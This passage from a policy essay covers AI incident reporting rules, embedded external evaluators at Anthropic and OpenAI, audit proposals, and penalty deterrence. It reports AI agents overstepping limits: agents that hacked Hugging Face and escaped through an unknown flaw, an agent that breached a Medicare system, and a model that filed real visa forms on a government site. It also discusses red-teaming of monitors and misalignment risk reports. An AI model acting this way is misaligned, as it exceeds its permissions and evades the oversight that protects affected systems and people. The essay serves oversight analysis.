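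A short deadline has drawbacks, because the people who understand an incident best are usually busy stopping it and early reports are often wrong. Wei and Heim suggest reporting the most severe incidents in phases, with a brief notice first and the details later. This would have suited the Medicare case, since Services Australia needed only a few facts to start closing the hole.

When a reporting deadline starts matters as much as how long it is. Under SB 53, a company could argue that it hadn't "discovered" an incident until its investigation was complete. The amended text from the New York State Senate makes this argument harder. It starts the 72 hours when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or when it learns enough to reasonably believe so, which means a company that has the facts can't delay its report by declining to reach a conclusion. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois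 Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes a similar test in Illinois.

But none of these rules covers the 54 days when OpenAI had records of the breach but hadn't found it. Legislators could count the reporting deadline from when a reasonably careful company would have discovered the incident, as American health privacy rules already do for data breaches. For AI agents, somebody would first have to decide what reasonable care means when a company runs billions of tests. It might be easier to require live monitoring of any agent that can reach the internet. GovAI also recommends more reliable ways to trace an agent to its developer, which would help victims raise the alarm themselves.

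### Telling another country

No American law clearly required OpenAI to tell Australia. SB 53 allows California's officials to pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, but doesn't mention foreign governments. Its 24-hour rule requires a developer to tell an "appropriate" authority, which could conceivably be a foreign police force, but only when someone might soon die or suffer serious injury. The EU's AI Act is more promising because, as Arnold and Llerena point out, the Commission and member states can share confidential information with countries outside the EU with which they have confidentiality agreements. They could then warn Australia, but the Act doesn't require them to.

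Data breach laws don't usually require the developer to report either, because they place the duty on the organisation that held the data. Services Australia couldn't report a breach it didn't know about. A simple remedy would be to make the developer notify the owner of any system its agent entered, wherever that system is, and send a copy to the developer's own regulator. Governments might want an exception for hostile states, but a rule with that exception would still have protected Australia.

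### What the EU can demand

The AI Office has the broadest powers to follow up a report, and has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since August 2026. Under the AI Act, the Commission can demand a developer's technical documentation and any further information it needs to check compliance. The request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and the developer can be fined for incorrect or misleading answers. If the answers are insufficient, the Office can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a serious risk across the EU, for example after a warning from its scientific panel. The Commission can require access to the model through the developer's ordinary interface or other technical means, including source code.

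These powers don't depend on whether an event meets the definition of a serious incident. The Commission could ask how OpenAI monitors its agents even if OpenAI had no duty to report what one of them did in Australia. But it would need some reason to ask, and in this case that reason became public only in September.

The Hugging Face attack is the first real test of these duties. According to Fischer and Presta, OpenAI reported it to the AI Office, which judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. California officials would have had no comparable power under SB 53 to demand more. Still, GovAI observes that the EU doesn't require independent external investigations or the routine sharing of lessons with other developers. OpenAI may also have a legal argument in any dispute, because it is uncertain whether the company had to report the attack at all.

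### The Super Intelligence Force's warning

The White House's Super Intelligence Force took up incident reporting in October, after Anthropic disclosed an accident involving one of its models. During a test, the model was supposed to complete a practice copy of a US visa form. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, explains that when the practice form failed to load, the model found and submitted the real one on a State Department website. It filed 20 incomplete applications, one in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them and found no damage to its systems. Anthropic told the department about the incident on 8 October.

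The Force responded that companies must disclose and remedy such incidents. Aydogan (2026), in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*, reports that the Force called this a national security obligation, not a voluntary step, but named no penalty or means of enforcement. Its leaders then warned that "delayed notification" and inadequate corrective action "will not be tolerated", according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. The Force discussed no new laws or rules at its first formal meeting, on 15 October. It had no statutory authority when Trump named its leaders, so a company that ignored the warning would risk displeasing the administration, which could harm the company, but wouldn't obviously break any law.

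Emil Michael, a Pentagon official and one of the Force's vice chairs, is to build the reporting system, which is meant to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. This scope is broader than any of the state definitions because it does not mention injury. The Force has not yet said publicly what counts as a jailbreak worth reporting, how quickly companies must report it, or whether anyone outside the executive branch will see the reports. The choice of a Pentagon official suggests that national security will come first. If so, the public might learn less from this system than from California's, which must produce an annual summary.

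In November the Force recommended that federal agencies allow at least 12 months of regulatory flexibility for companies that voluntarily report cybersecurity incidents and vulnerabilities in good faith, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a CSIS newsletter. *Media Monitor* presents this mainly as relief for companies that suffer AI-driven attacks. 金融界's *白宫呼吁放宽责任追究 鼓励AI企业上报安全事件* (2026), from a Chinese financial news site, instead describes it as a way to encourage AI developers to report, and as a reversal of October's warning. The difference matters because a hospital that reports an attack by somebody else's agent deserves more leniency than the company that lost track of the agent.

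The two approaches can be compatible, since a government can punish companies for staying silent and be more lenient with those that report promptly. But the October warning also covered inadequate corrective action, and reporting a problem should not excuse a company from responsibility for failing to correct it adequately.

### Should reports be protected from punishment?

Companies will be reluctant to report accidents if regulators and plaintiffs can use the reports against them. Aviation has the best-known solution. American pilots, air traffic controllers and other aviation workers can report mistakes and hazards to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs for the aviation regulator, the FAA. NASA removes identifying details, and with some exceptions the FAA can't use the reports for enforcement. The FAA also generally waives the penalty for an inadvertent violation if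 the person reports it within ten days, but accidents and crimes don't qualify.

Wei and Heim report that the system has received more than two million reports since it began in 1975 and has revealed hazards that no other source had. They attribute its success partly to these protections and partly to NASA, which people trust because it doesn't regulate airlines. The FAA also involved the industry early in the design.

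Legal protection alone doesn't produce reports. The American railway regulator copied the model, again with NASA in charge, but it largely failed. Only 23 of about 800 railway companies took part, and some of them left because they thought it was ineffective.

AI developers might behave more like the railways, because they compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share technical information. Removing names would achieve little, because a description of the model would often identify its developer. The aviation system mainly protects individuals. The closest equivalent in AI would be an engineer at OpenAI reporting that a colleague's agent nearly escaped, so whistleblower protection is also relevant. OpenAI reporting its own failure is more like an airline reporting a crash, which airlines must do whether or not they get anything in return.

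Evidence also supports requiring companies to report to officials who can punish them. Wei and Heim cite research on American data breach laws, which found that complaints of identity theft fell by about 10% on average where companies had to report breaches to state attorneys general. Companies may have taken more care because they feared enforcement. Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data, so companies didn't report them even when the thieves had also taken the key. In states that closed this loophole, complaints about data breaches fell by 13%.

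Wei and Heim conclude that one system can rarely serve both learning and accountability, and that governments may need separate ones. In aviation, airlines must report serious accidents, and an independent board with no regulatory authority investigates them. A separate confidential system collects reports of smaller problems, which are much more common. For AI, this suggests protecting reports of near misses that nobody would otherwise hear about and treating serious incidents more strictly.

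Moran's bill combines the two in another way. It makes reports compulsory and penalizes companies that fail to file them, but bars courts and agencies from using a report against the company that sent it. Prosecutors could still use evidence they obtained independently. If such a law had protected OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face attack, California's attorney general could have built a case on Hugging Face's records or OpenAI's original logs. This seems a fair compromise, since reporting would not harm the company or give it immunity for what it had done.

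Another clause goes too far by barring federal, state and local governments from using the information to "regulate" the developer. The bill allows exceptions for responding to risks to national security or public safety, but a company could still argue in court that a new monitoring rule relied improperly on its report. Officials would then know about a weakness but be unsure whether they could require anyone to fix it.

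GovAI recommends testing such protections in pilot schemes before adopting them widely. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* supports liability protection as part of a regulatory regime. For a voluntary scheme, it also suggests that developers pay a deposit, which is gradually returned if they take part in good faith. Any protection should at least depend on how quickly a company reports. OpenAI waited 29 days to tell a government about a vulnerability in its systems, and a company that waits that long should not receive the same treatment as one that reports the next day.

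### What the state owes in return

The Medicare emails show that governments have duties here too. OpenAI chose a poor address, but Services Australia then took almost 36 hours to notice a message about a security flaw in one of its own systems. A government that demands notice within 72 hours should have a contact point that is staffed at all hours.

It should also avoid asking for the same report several times. A developer could soon have to report a single qualifying incident to an office in California, an office in New York, and both the emergency agency and the attorney general in Illinois. SB 53 sensibly lets California accept compliance with a federal reporting rule instead of its own if the federal rule is equivalent or stricter. Congress has not yet passed one.

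Confidentiality is the part of the bargain that governments have written into law most fully. California exempts incident reports from its public records law, and officials must strongly consider the risks to trade secrets and security before passing reports on. Moran's bill has a similar exemption and lets companies keep their legal privileges when they report. These protections make it easier for companies to be frank, but they also make it hard for outsiders to find out if officials fail to act on a report. Moran's bill reduces this problem by requiring the Commerce Department to inform congressional leaders and committee chairs of each report within 30 days, or within 48 hours if there is an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm.

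Governments have made fewer firm promises about sharing what they know. The agents that attacked Hugging Face escaped by exploiting a previously unknown software flaw, and other companies using the same software needed to know about it. Arnold and Llerena argue that governments should be able to pass such information to vulnerable companies and, where appropriate, to the public, but SB 53 doesn't require California to warn anyone.

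Developers also need security help that they can't buy. In 2024, the research organisation RAND identified 38 distinct ways to attack model weights and described five levels of security for protecting them, the highest of which is meant to withstand the most capable states. RAND judged that companies could not yet reach that level and would need the national security community's help to do so. Intelligence agencies may know which foreign groups are targeting a developer and how they work, while the developer can see the intrusion, and stopping a theft takes information from both.

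The terms of this exchange should be written down. If officials can give or withhold security help as they please, a developer may hesitate to challenge an unreasonable demand for information, and its rivals may suspect that it gets better warnings because it is on good terms with the White House. A published agreement could commit the government to warning a developer of any specific threat to its systems within a fixed time, whether or not the company had cooperated on other matters.

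## Independent auditors and evaluators inside companies

An outsider with access to OpenAI's records might have found the Medicare breach sooner than the company's own staff did. The six companies that signed the White House accord have until the end of 2026 to hire an external auditor. Anthropic and OpenAI have gone further by agreeing to host embedded assessors, outside evaluators who work inside the company with continuing access to some of its systems and staff.

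### What an outside check can establish

In the simplest kind of audit, the auditor compares what a company did with what its documents require. If a safety framework requires a committee to approve each release, an auditor can read the minutes and check that the approval came before the release. This takes little knowledge of AI, and two auditors would probably reach the same answer. But a company can pass this kind of audit even if its framework is weak.

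Finding out whether a control works takes more skill, because the auditor has to try to defeat it. In early 2026, a staff member from METR, the nonprofit evaluator, spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own AI agents and discovered several new vulnerabilities. In October METR published the results of a similar exercise at OpenAI, which also revealed new weaknesses.

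A result with no missed attacks would have been harder to interpret. A monitor that misses 1% of attacks still has about a 5% chance of catching every attack in a test of 300 (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), so testers who see no misses can't confidently rule out a failure rate just under 1%. That rate may be too high for a company that runs agents billions of times. A real agent may also try something the testers didn't think of.

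The hardest question is whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes eight claims to support its view that misaligned models, meaning models with aims their developer didn't intend, posed a low risk. One is that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment" is very unlikely. No test can show directly that a model lacks a flaw nobody has found, and Anthropic acknowledges that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes. Even if an evaluator and a company agreed on the probability of a disaster, they could disagree about whether it was low enough. That disagreement would be partly about values, and an evaluator has no special authority to settle it on behalf of the people at risk.

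Financial auditors certify that a company's accounts follow accounting standards, and mostly avoid the harder question of whether the company is a good investment. AI evaluators have no comparable standards, yet the public mainly wants them to answer the harder kind of question, such as whether a system is safe.

### METR's access to Anthropic

Until recently, outside evaluators usually tested a model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. A misaligned model could do serious damage inside the company long before release. Much of the risk also depends on the company's procedures, which an outsider can't examine by querying the model.

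In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving an outside team "ongoing, employee-like access". Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that the company had begun giving METR this access. Six METR staff have company laptops, desks and roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues.

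METR will publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic gave up the right to veto them but can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. According to *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report that quotes the terms, METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted content. Anthropic also works with SecureBio, a biosecurity group, and the consulting firm Accenture, which have less access and more limited rights to publish.

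Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking, in which regulators station resident examiners at the largest banks. The comparison makes the arrangement sound stronger than it is, because METR's team has none of the examiners' legal powers. Bank examiners work for the government, have a legal right to see the books and can start proceedings that force a bank to change, and the bank can't remove them. Even so, an internal review for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York in 2009 found that its examiners had become too deferential to the banks where they worked. METR's team will be just as exposed to that kind of influence.

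### What METR found

METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports several times, and its two most recent rounds of work show how much difference access makes.

On 20 October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published METR's view of the August report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They call the review "relatively lightweight". They had read the internal version of the report but did not have the new access. Anthropic could have vetoed the review. It made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions.

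METR's best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic had concluded, but it based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and less on the company's safeguards and alignment training. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Capabilities are growing quickly, so an argument that depends on their limits will stop working.

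The review also drew on examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version of its report. After seeing them, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Outside readers could not have reached that conclusion from the published text.

The second round, published on 5 November, went much deeper. It examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research, which could leave people less time to notice and fix problems. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on computing, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic provided free access to its models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

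METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. The main measurement, which used a company version of an index that combines many benchmarks, gave 1.9, while other reasonable analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI itself caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%.

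These are frank estimates of something very hard to measure. Outsiders can't check them properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and quotes Anthropic's explanation that it removed information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still state its main conclusions about risk freely.

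Access to the private version of the document revealed detail missing from Anthropic's public statement. Anthropic said publicly in August that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version expressed less certainty. Its central estimate was just below two, and the company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public statement was defensible, but it omitted how close the estimate was to two.

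In its companion review of that part of the August report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluator METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

Earlier redactions seem to have mattered less. In March, METR examined a report on possible sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and judged that publishing the five passages Anthropic had removed would have added little to public understanding (METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026)). Participants in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot covering Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, approved what METR could disclose, but METR found that, with exceptions it noted in the text, they had withheld nothing important to its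 conclusions. November was probably different because the evidence concerned how fast a company is progressing and why, which its competitors also want to know.

A committee of the British House of Commons asked Anthropic about the November redactions. In a letter of 4 December, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) refused on the company's behalf to provide the unredacted report and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". A parliamentary committee is a forum in Bovens's sense, but this one could question the company without being able to see the evidence. One compromise would be to let a public body with secure facilities, such as UK AISI, read the full version and tell the committee whether METR's conclusions followed from it.

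### Is METR independent enough?

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not one. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that under the rules for accountants, an auditor who had lived with or dated the people under audit would have a conflict of interest. METR is also small, and Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time.

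METR has some protection against financial pressure because it raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026. Its published criticism of Anthropic is some evidence that it can speak freely. However, an evaluator that wanted to keep its access might still withhold its most damaging findings without outsiders ever knowing.

Gyges's last objection is the most serious. An evaluator that takes no fee can still depend on the company, because it needs access to do the work its donors fund. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* says that METR had not intended to claim "to be providing meaningful oversight or accountability". METR has since gained much better access without gaining more authority.

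### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI followed in November with four agreements. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names the assessors as METR; Apollo Research and Transluce, which study model behaviour; and Goodfire, a company that analyses the internal workings of models. The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can ask them to redact confidential information or delay publication.

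| Assessor | What it examines | Size or length | Main limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Six people, continuing | Redactions in preset categories; no veto |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to undermine their developer's control, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people, four months | Redactions of confidential information; OpenAI must confirm what employees say, unless Apollo can establish it independently |
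| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December | Redactions of non-public information; no results on models used only internally |
| METR at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date | One training run at first; a second study, of monitoring, agreed in outline | Redactions and delays on request |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Model internals, to help debug and monitor training | Several embedded researchers | Redactions and delays on request; reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

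Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is unusually open about the pilot's terms. Transluce will see a few models, including at least one unreleased model, along with their raw written reasoning and many records of past training and test runs. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers computing and provides equipment. OpenAI approves individual Transluce staff and decides whether to grant further access, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

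The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a serious limitation. If Transluce found that an unreleased model often deceived its users, the public wouldn't learn of it from the report. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board would learn of it, because it receives the complete findings. Transluce can also take disputes to the committee. This gives the board a way to learn about problems without relying on management, but the committee is part of the organisation it is supposed to hold to account.

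Under its agreement with OpenAI, Apollo Research will write two reports, one on whether training rewards models for subverting their developer and one on testing, internal use and detection. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's right to publicly explain the limits of its work an essential part of the agreement. OpenAI can't demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable.

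The rule on employees' remarks deserves scrutiny because it gives the company influence over potentially embarrassing information. If an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was off for a weekend, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo finds independent evidence, such as a log. The rule does stop an evaluator from publishing gossip as fact, and Apollo may at least report that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how that affected its conclusions.

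Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements fall short of Sam Altman's promise in September to match Anthropic's employee-level access. Mowshowitz also thinks Goodfire's work looks much like contracting. That seems fair, since the work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers and may well make models safer without making OpenAI more accountable.

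It is too early to say what the OpenAI agreements will reveal. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on the company's decisions.

### Proposals to make audits compulsory

Legislators have proposed several ways to make companies legally required to accept independent audits, which now depend on the company's permission. The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft from June 2026, would require large frontier developers to retain a licensed independent verification organisation within a year of enactment and every six months after that. FPF explains that the organisation would check whether the developer had complied with the act, which is the easiest kind of check, and whether its efforts to reduce catastrophic risk were adequate,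 which is the hardest.

Each report would assess the developer's safety framework, risk monitoring and internal controls, and identify any "failure, deficiency, or material weakness". The director of CAISI could order an extra audit after a critical safety incident or a substantial change to a model. The verifier might also have to write a supplementary report if new information cast doubt on an earlier finding that the developer was managing its risks well. This addition is sensible because a developer can release several models in six months.

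In July the sponsors turned the core of the draft into the FRONTIER Act. As introduced, the bill would require an annual independent audit of large developers. The largest of these, about five companies, would also have to retain a licensed verification organisation for continuing assessment. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, would report each year on whether the new audit industry was still independent of the companies it audits. A revised version would have the government assign the evaluators. The SAFE AI Act would rely on government evaluators instead.

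Illinois is the only state that has enacted an audit requirement for AI developers. It doesn't license auditors, so a developer can hire any firm that meets the statute's terms. Virginia considered a licensing system in 2026 but instead asked a legislative commission to study one.

Government evaluators have no commercial reason to please a developer. But they would need far more staff than CAISI has, and they answer to an administration that may want a particular company to succeed or fail. Licensed private bodies could pay more and hire faster. Licensing gives the government some control over them, as long as officials understand the work well enough to recognise a bad audit.

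### Ball's market in private regulators

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes voluntary certification for AI developers. A government commission would license several private bodies, and each would set technical standards, certify developers that met them and audit those developers once a year. To give developers a strong incentive to seek certification, the framework would make them immune, once certified, from lawsuits over harm that other people caused by misusing their models.

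If somebody used a certified company's model to attack a hospital's computers, the hospital could sue the company for recklessness, deceit or gross negligence, but not for ordinary negligence. This immunity would not cover harm from a company's own use of its models, so it would not have protected OpenAI after its agents hacked Hugging Face.

Ball mainly argues that the alternative is worse, because without such a system, judges and juries with no special knowledge of AI would write the first safety standards, in whatever order lawsuits arrived. American law doesn't make a telephone company pay for frauds its customers commit by phone, and Ball thinks a technology as general as AI should have similar protection. Private bodies could also experiment with new methods, including using AI to monitor AI, more easily than a single agency could.

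Developers might choose the most lenient private regulator. Ball proposes to deter this with collective punishment. If the commission found that a regulator had ignored violations, it could revoke that regulator's licence, and every developer the regulator had certified would lose its immunity. Developers would then have a reason to avoid lax regulators, especially any that had certified a careless rival.

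This might work in an industry with hundreds of companies, but the frontier has only about five. A single revocation could immediately expose most of the frontier to lawsuits, so officials might hesitate to do it. Ball accepts that revocation is a blunt instrument and suggests ways to soften the bargain. One is to limit the immunity to harm below a threshold, such as $500 million of property damage, with a weaker presumption in the developer's favour above it. That would help victims of the worst disasters, for which insurance and ordinary compensation are least likely to be enough.

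To protect the private regulators' independence, Ball suggests making their staff sell any shares in AI companies, keeping people who recently worked in the industry off their boards, and capping the proportion of staff with industry experience. These rules address personal conflicts of interest, but each regulator would still need developers to choose it.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on whether auditor independence matters comes from pollution control. In the Indian state of Gujarat, certain industrial plants had to submit an annual environmental audit, and each plant chose and paid its auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports a two-year randomised trial of 473 plants, in which the researchers worked with the state regulator to change the auditors' incentives.

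About half the plants kept the existing system. For the rest, the researchers changed several things together:

- the regulator's side assigned auditors to plants at random
- a central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee
- independent teams returned to a random sample of plants and repeated the measurements
- in the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

The researchers also measured pollution at plants in both groups and compared the results with the auditors' reports. Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates in the air, but the true figure was 59%. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit.

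Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading complied. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time also reported more honestly under the new one, so the difference came from the incentives and not from selecting more honest auditors. The plants reduced their pollution in response, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and most of the reduction came from the worst polluters.

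An auditor who depends on a client for future business has a reason to overlook its faults, and this should be as true of AI developers as of polluters. A legislature could have a public body assign auditors and pay them from a levy on developers. It would also need to guarantee the auditors access by law.

Other parts of the experiment are harder to copy. The researchers could tell when an auditor had lied because a second team could measure the same chimney. At an AI company, a second team could also repeat a check of committee minutes or a fixed set of attacks on a monitor. But no instrument measures the true probability of a catastrophe, so nobody could pay an evaluator for estimating it accurately. In EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Irene Solaiman, who leads policy at Hugging Face, makes the related point that expertise and repeatable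 tests matter as well as access.

The Gujarat trial also can't show how much each change contributed, because the plants received most of them as a package. The plants had a reason to clean up because the audits went to a regulator that could punish them and even close the worst offenders. A more honest audit of a frontier developer would achieve less if nobody with authority received it.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

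Delegated certification can fail even under a strong regulator. The FAA, the American aviation regulator, has long let aircraft manufacturers' employees do some of its certification work. Boeing paid its employees who did this work, but they represented the FAA when they checked that a design met the agency's rules.

Boeing equipped the 737 MAX with software called MCAS that could push the nose down in response to a single sensor. Faulty readings triggered it on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and both planes crashed, killing a total of 346 people. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure investigated and published *The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* in 2020.

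The committee found that in 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation and considered the outcome catastrophic. At least four of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about this, but none of them told the agency. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of respondents in that role said they had perceived potential "undue pressure". The failure to report the simulator result closely resembles the earlier example of a developer that withholds a bad test result, except that here the people who knew were supposed to monitor the company for the regulator.

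Embedded assessors at AI companies have one advantage over the company employees who represent the FAA, because they work for someone else and the company can't block their promotion. In most other respects they are worse off. The FAA could legally refuse approval, and it had detailed engineering standards and decades of accident investigations to draw on. AI evaluators have none of these, and METR has no duty to a regulator. After the crashes, Congress required the FAA to approve each employee who represents it, whereas OpenAI itself approves Transluce's staff.

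The 737 MAX is therefore a better warning about licensed verification than about today's voluntary pilots. A government that delegates its judgement to private verifiers can gradually lose the ability to question them. To prevent this, it would need to keep some of its own expert evaluators, repeat a sample of the verifiers' work and require them to report serious findings to it directly. The FRONTIER Act includes one such reporting duty, which gives verifiers of the largest developers 72 hours to refer grounds for emergency action to the Commerce Department.

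### Too few auditors

All these systems need people who understand frontier models and don't work for the companies that build them, and such people are scarce. METR already assesses both Anthropic and OpenAI. Apollo has worked with OpenAI to stress-test OpenAI's methods for preventing deceptive behaviour, so it may have to judge a system that its research helped to shape. OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, according to a report by The Information that Mowshowitz cites. Random assignment loses much of its value when the pool contains only a few organisations and most of them have ties to the companies.

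Employee-like access also makes evaluators attractive targets for thieves and spies. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed METR's public systems, though METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive. An evaluator with deep access to several developers would hold secrets from all of them, and a small nonprofit will find it hard to match the developers' security. Working only on a developer's premises reduces this risk, but it leaves the developer in control of the equipment and records the evaluator uses.

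Common standards are starting to appear. Transluce will describe its working conditions using AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for minimum operating conditions. This should make it easier to compare evaluators' independence, though it doesn't settle how to measure the risks themselves. Legislators could reasonably begin by requiring the checks that two competent auditors can repeat. They could have evaluators publish judgements of overall risk as opinions, with their reasoning and disagreements, because a pass or fail certificate would suggest more precision than anyone in the field can yet offer.

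## Penalties, orders and liability

The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft from June 2026, would let officials fine a developer for failing to hire an auditor or for denying the auditor timely access to records. But Bullock (2026) points out in *Congress Should Do Something* that a developer that met both requirements might not have to act on what the auditor found. A duty is enforceable only if somebody is likely to discover a breach, an authority can act on it, and the company then loses more than it gained from the breach.

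### When breaking a rule pays

The economist Gary Becker set out the basic reasoning in 1968. A penalty deters a company that weighs costs against benefits if

p × F > g

where p is the chance that the company ends up paying, F is the penalty, and g is the gain from the breach. Several things have to happen before a company pays. If there is an 80% chance that somebody discovers the breach, a 70% chance that the authorities then bring a case and a 90% chance that they win, p is about 50%.

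A hypothetical developer with yearly revenue of $36.5 billion, or $100 million a day, skips a required safety test and releases its new model ten days early. It makes an extra $5 million of profit on each of those days, or $50 million in total.

| Maximum penalty | Total | Expected cost at a 50% chance of paying | Chance of paying needed to outweigh the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million for one violation | $1 million | $0.5 million | No chance is high enough |
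| $1 million a day for 30 days | $30 million | $15 million | No chance is high enough |
| 3% of yearly turnover | $1.095 billion | $547.5 million | About 5% |

The company takes in $1 million in revenue about every 14 minutes. Better detection wouldn't make a penalty of $1 million, or even $30 million, an effective deterrent, because the company would still profit from the breach if it were certain to pay. With a fine of 3% of revenue, roughly a one-in-twenty chance of paying would be enough to remove the expected profit. A daily penalty of $1 million would cost the company only 1% of its annual revenue even if the breach lasted a whole year.

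These are maximum penalties, and courts often impose less. Even a small fine can do more damage than its amount suggests, because customers and staff may leave. But the gain from a breach could also be far larger than ten days of extra profit. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Policy can still work on short timelines*, report that Anthropic sold shares to the public in November at a valuation of $1.3 trillion. If a breach protected a lead worth 1% of such a valuation, the gain would be $13 billion, which could far exceed a fine of 3% of the company's turnover.

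The inequality also assumes that the company knows it is breaking a rule. According to California's complaint, OpenAI didn't learn that its agents had attacked Hugging Face until Hugging Face told it, so nobody at OpenAI was calculating whether the attack would be profitable. Penalties can still give a careless company a reason to spend more on monitoring, but only if the law punishes it for missing what it should have noticed.

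### What companies can be fined

| Law | Maximum penalty | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | $1 million per violation | The attorney general |
| New York RAISE Act | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | The attorney general |
| Illinois SB 315 | $3 million for repeat violations | The attorney general |
| EU AI Act, for general-purpose models | 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The European Commission, through the AI Office |

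Since the state laws set a maximum per violation, the maximum total penalty depends on how a court counts violations. If a misleading safety report stays online for 100 days, a court might find one violation or 100. The invented company gains $50 million and has a 50% chance of paying a penalty, so the expected penalty would exceed the gain only if California's attorney general persuaded a court to find more than 100 violations and impose the maximum for each.

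The Great American AI Act draft would treat each day as a separate violation, with a maximum penalty of $1 million. FPF suggests this may be weaker than the state laws, which don't clearly limit a continuing violation to one penalty a day. A Senate bill that Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025 would make federal review of the most powerful models mandatory and fine companies at least $1 million a day for failing to comply, according to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). The invented company could afford even that minimum for a month.

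Industry seems to object more to some of the duties than to the fines. In the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, the trade group NetChoice objects that the June draft's audits and data sharing could expose trade secrets. This makes sense if a company expects the audits to cost more than the penalties.

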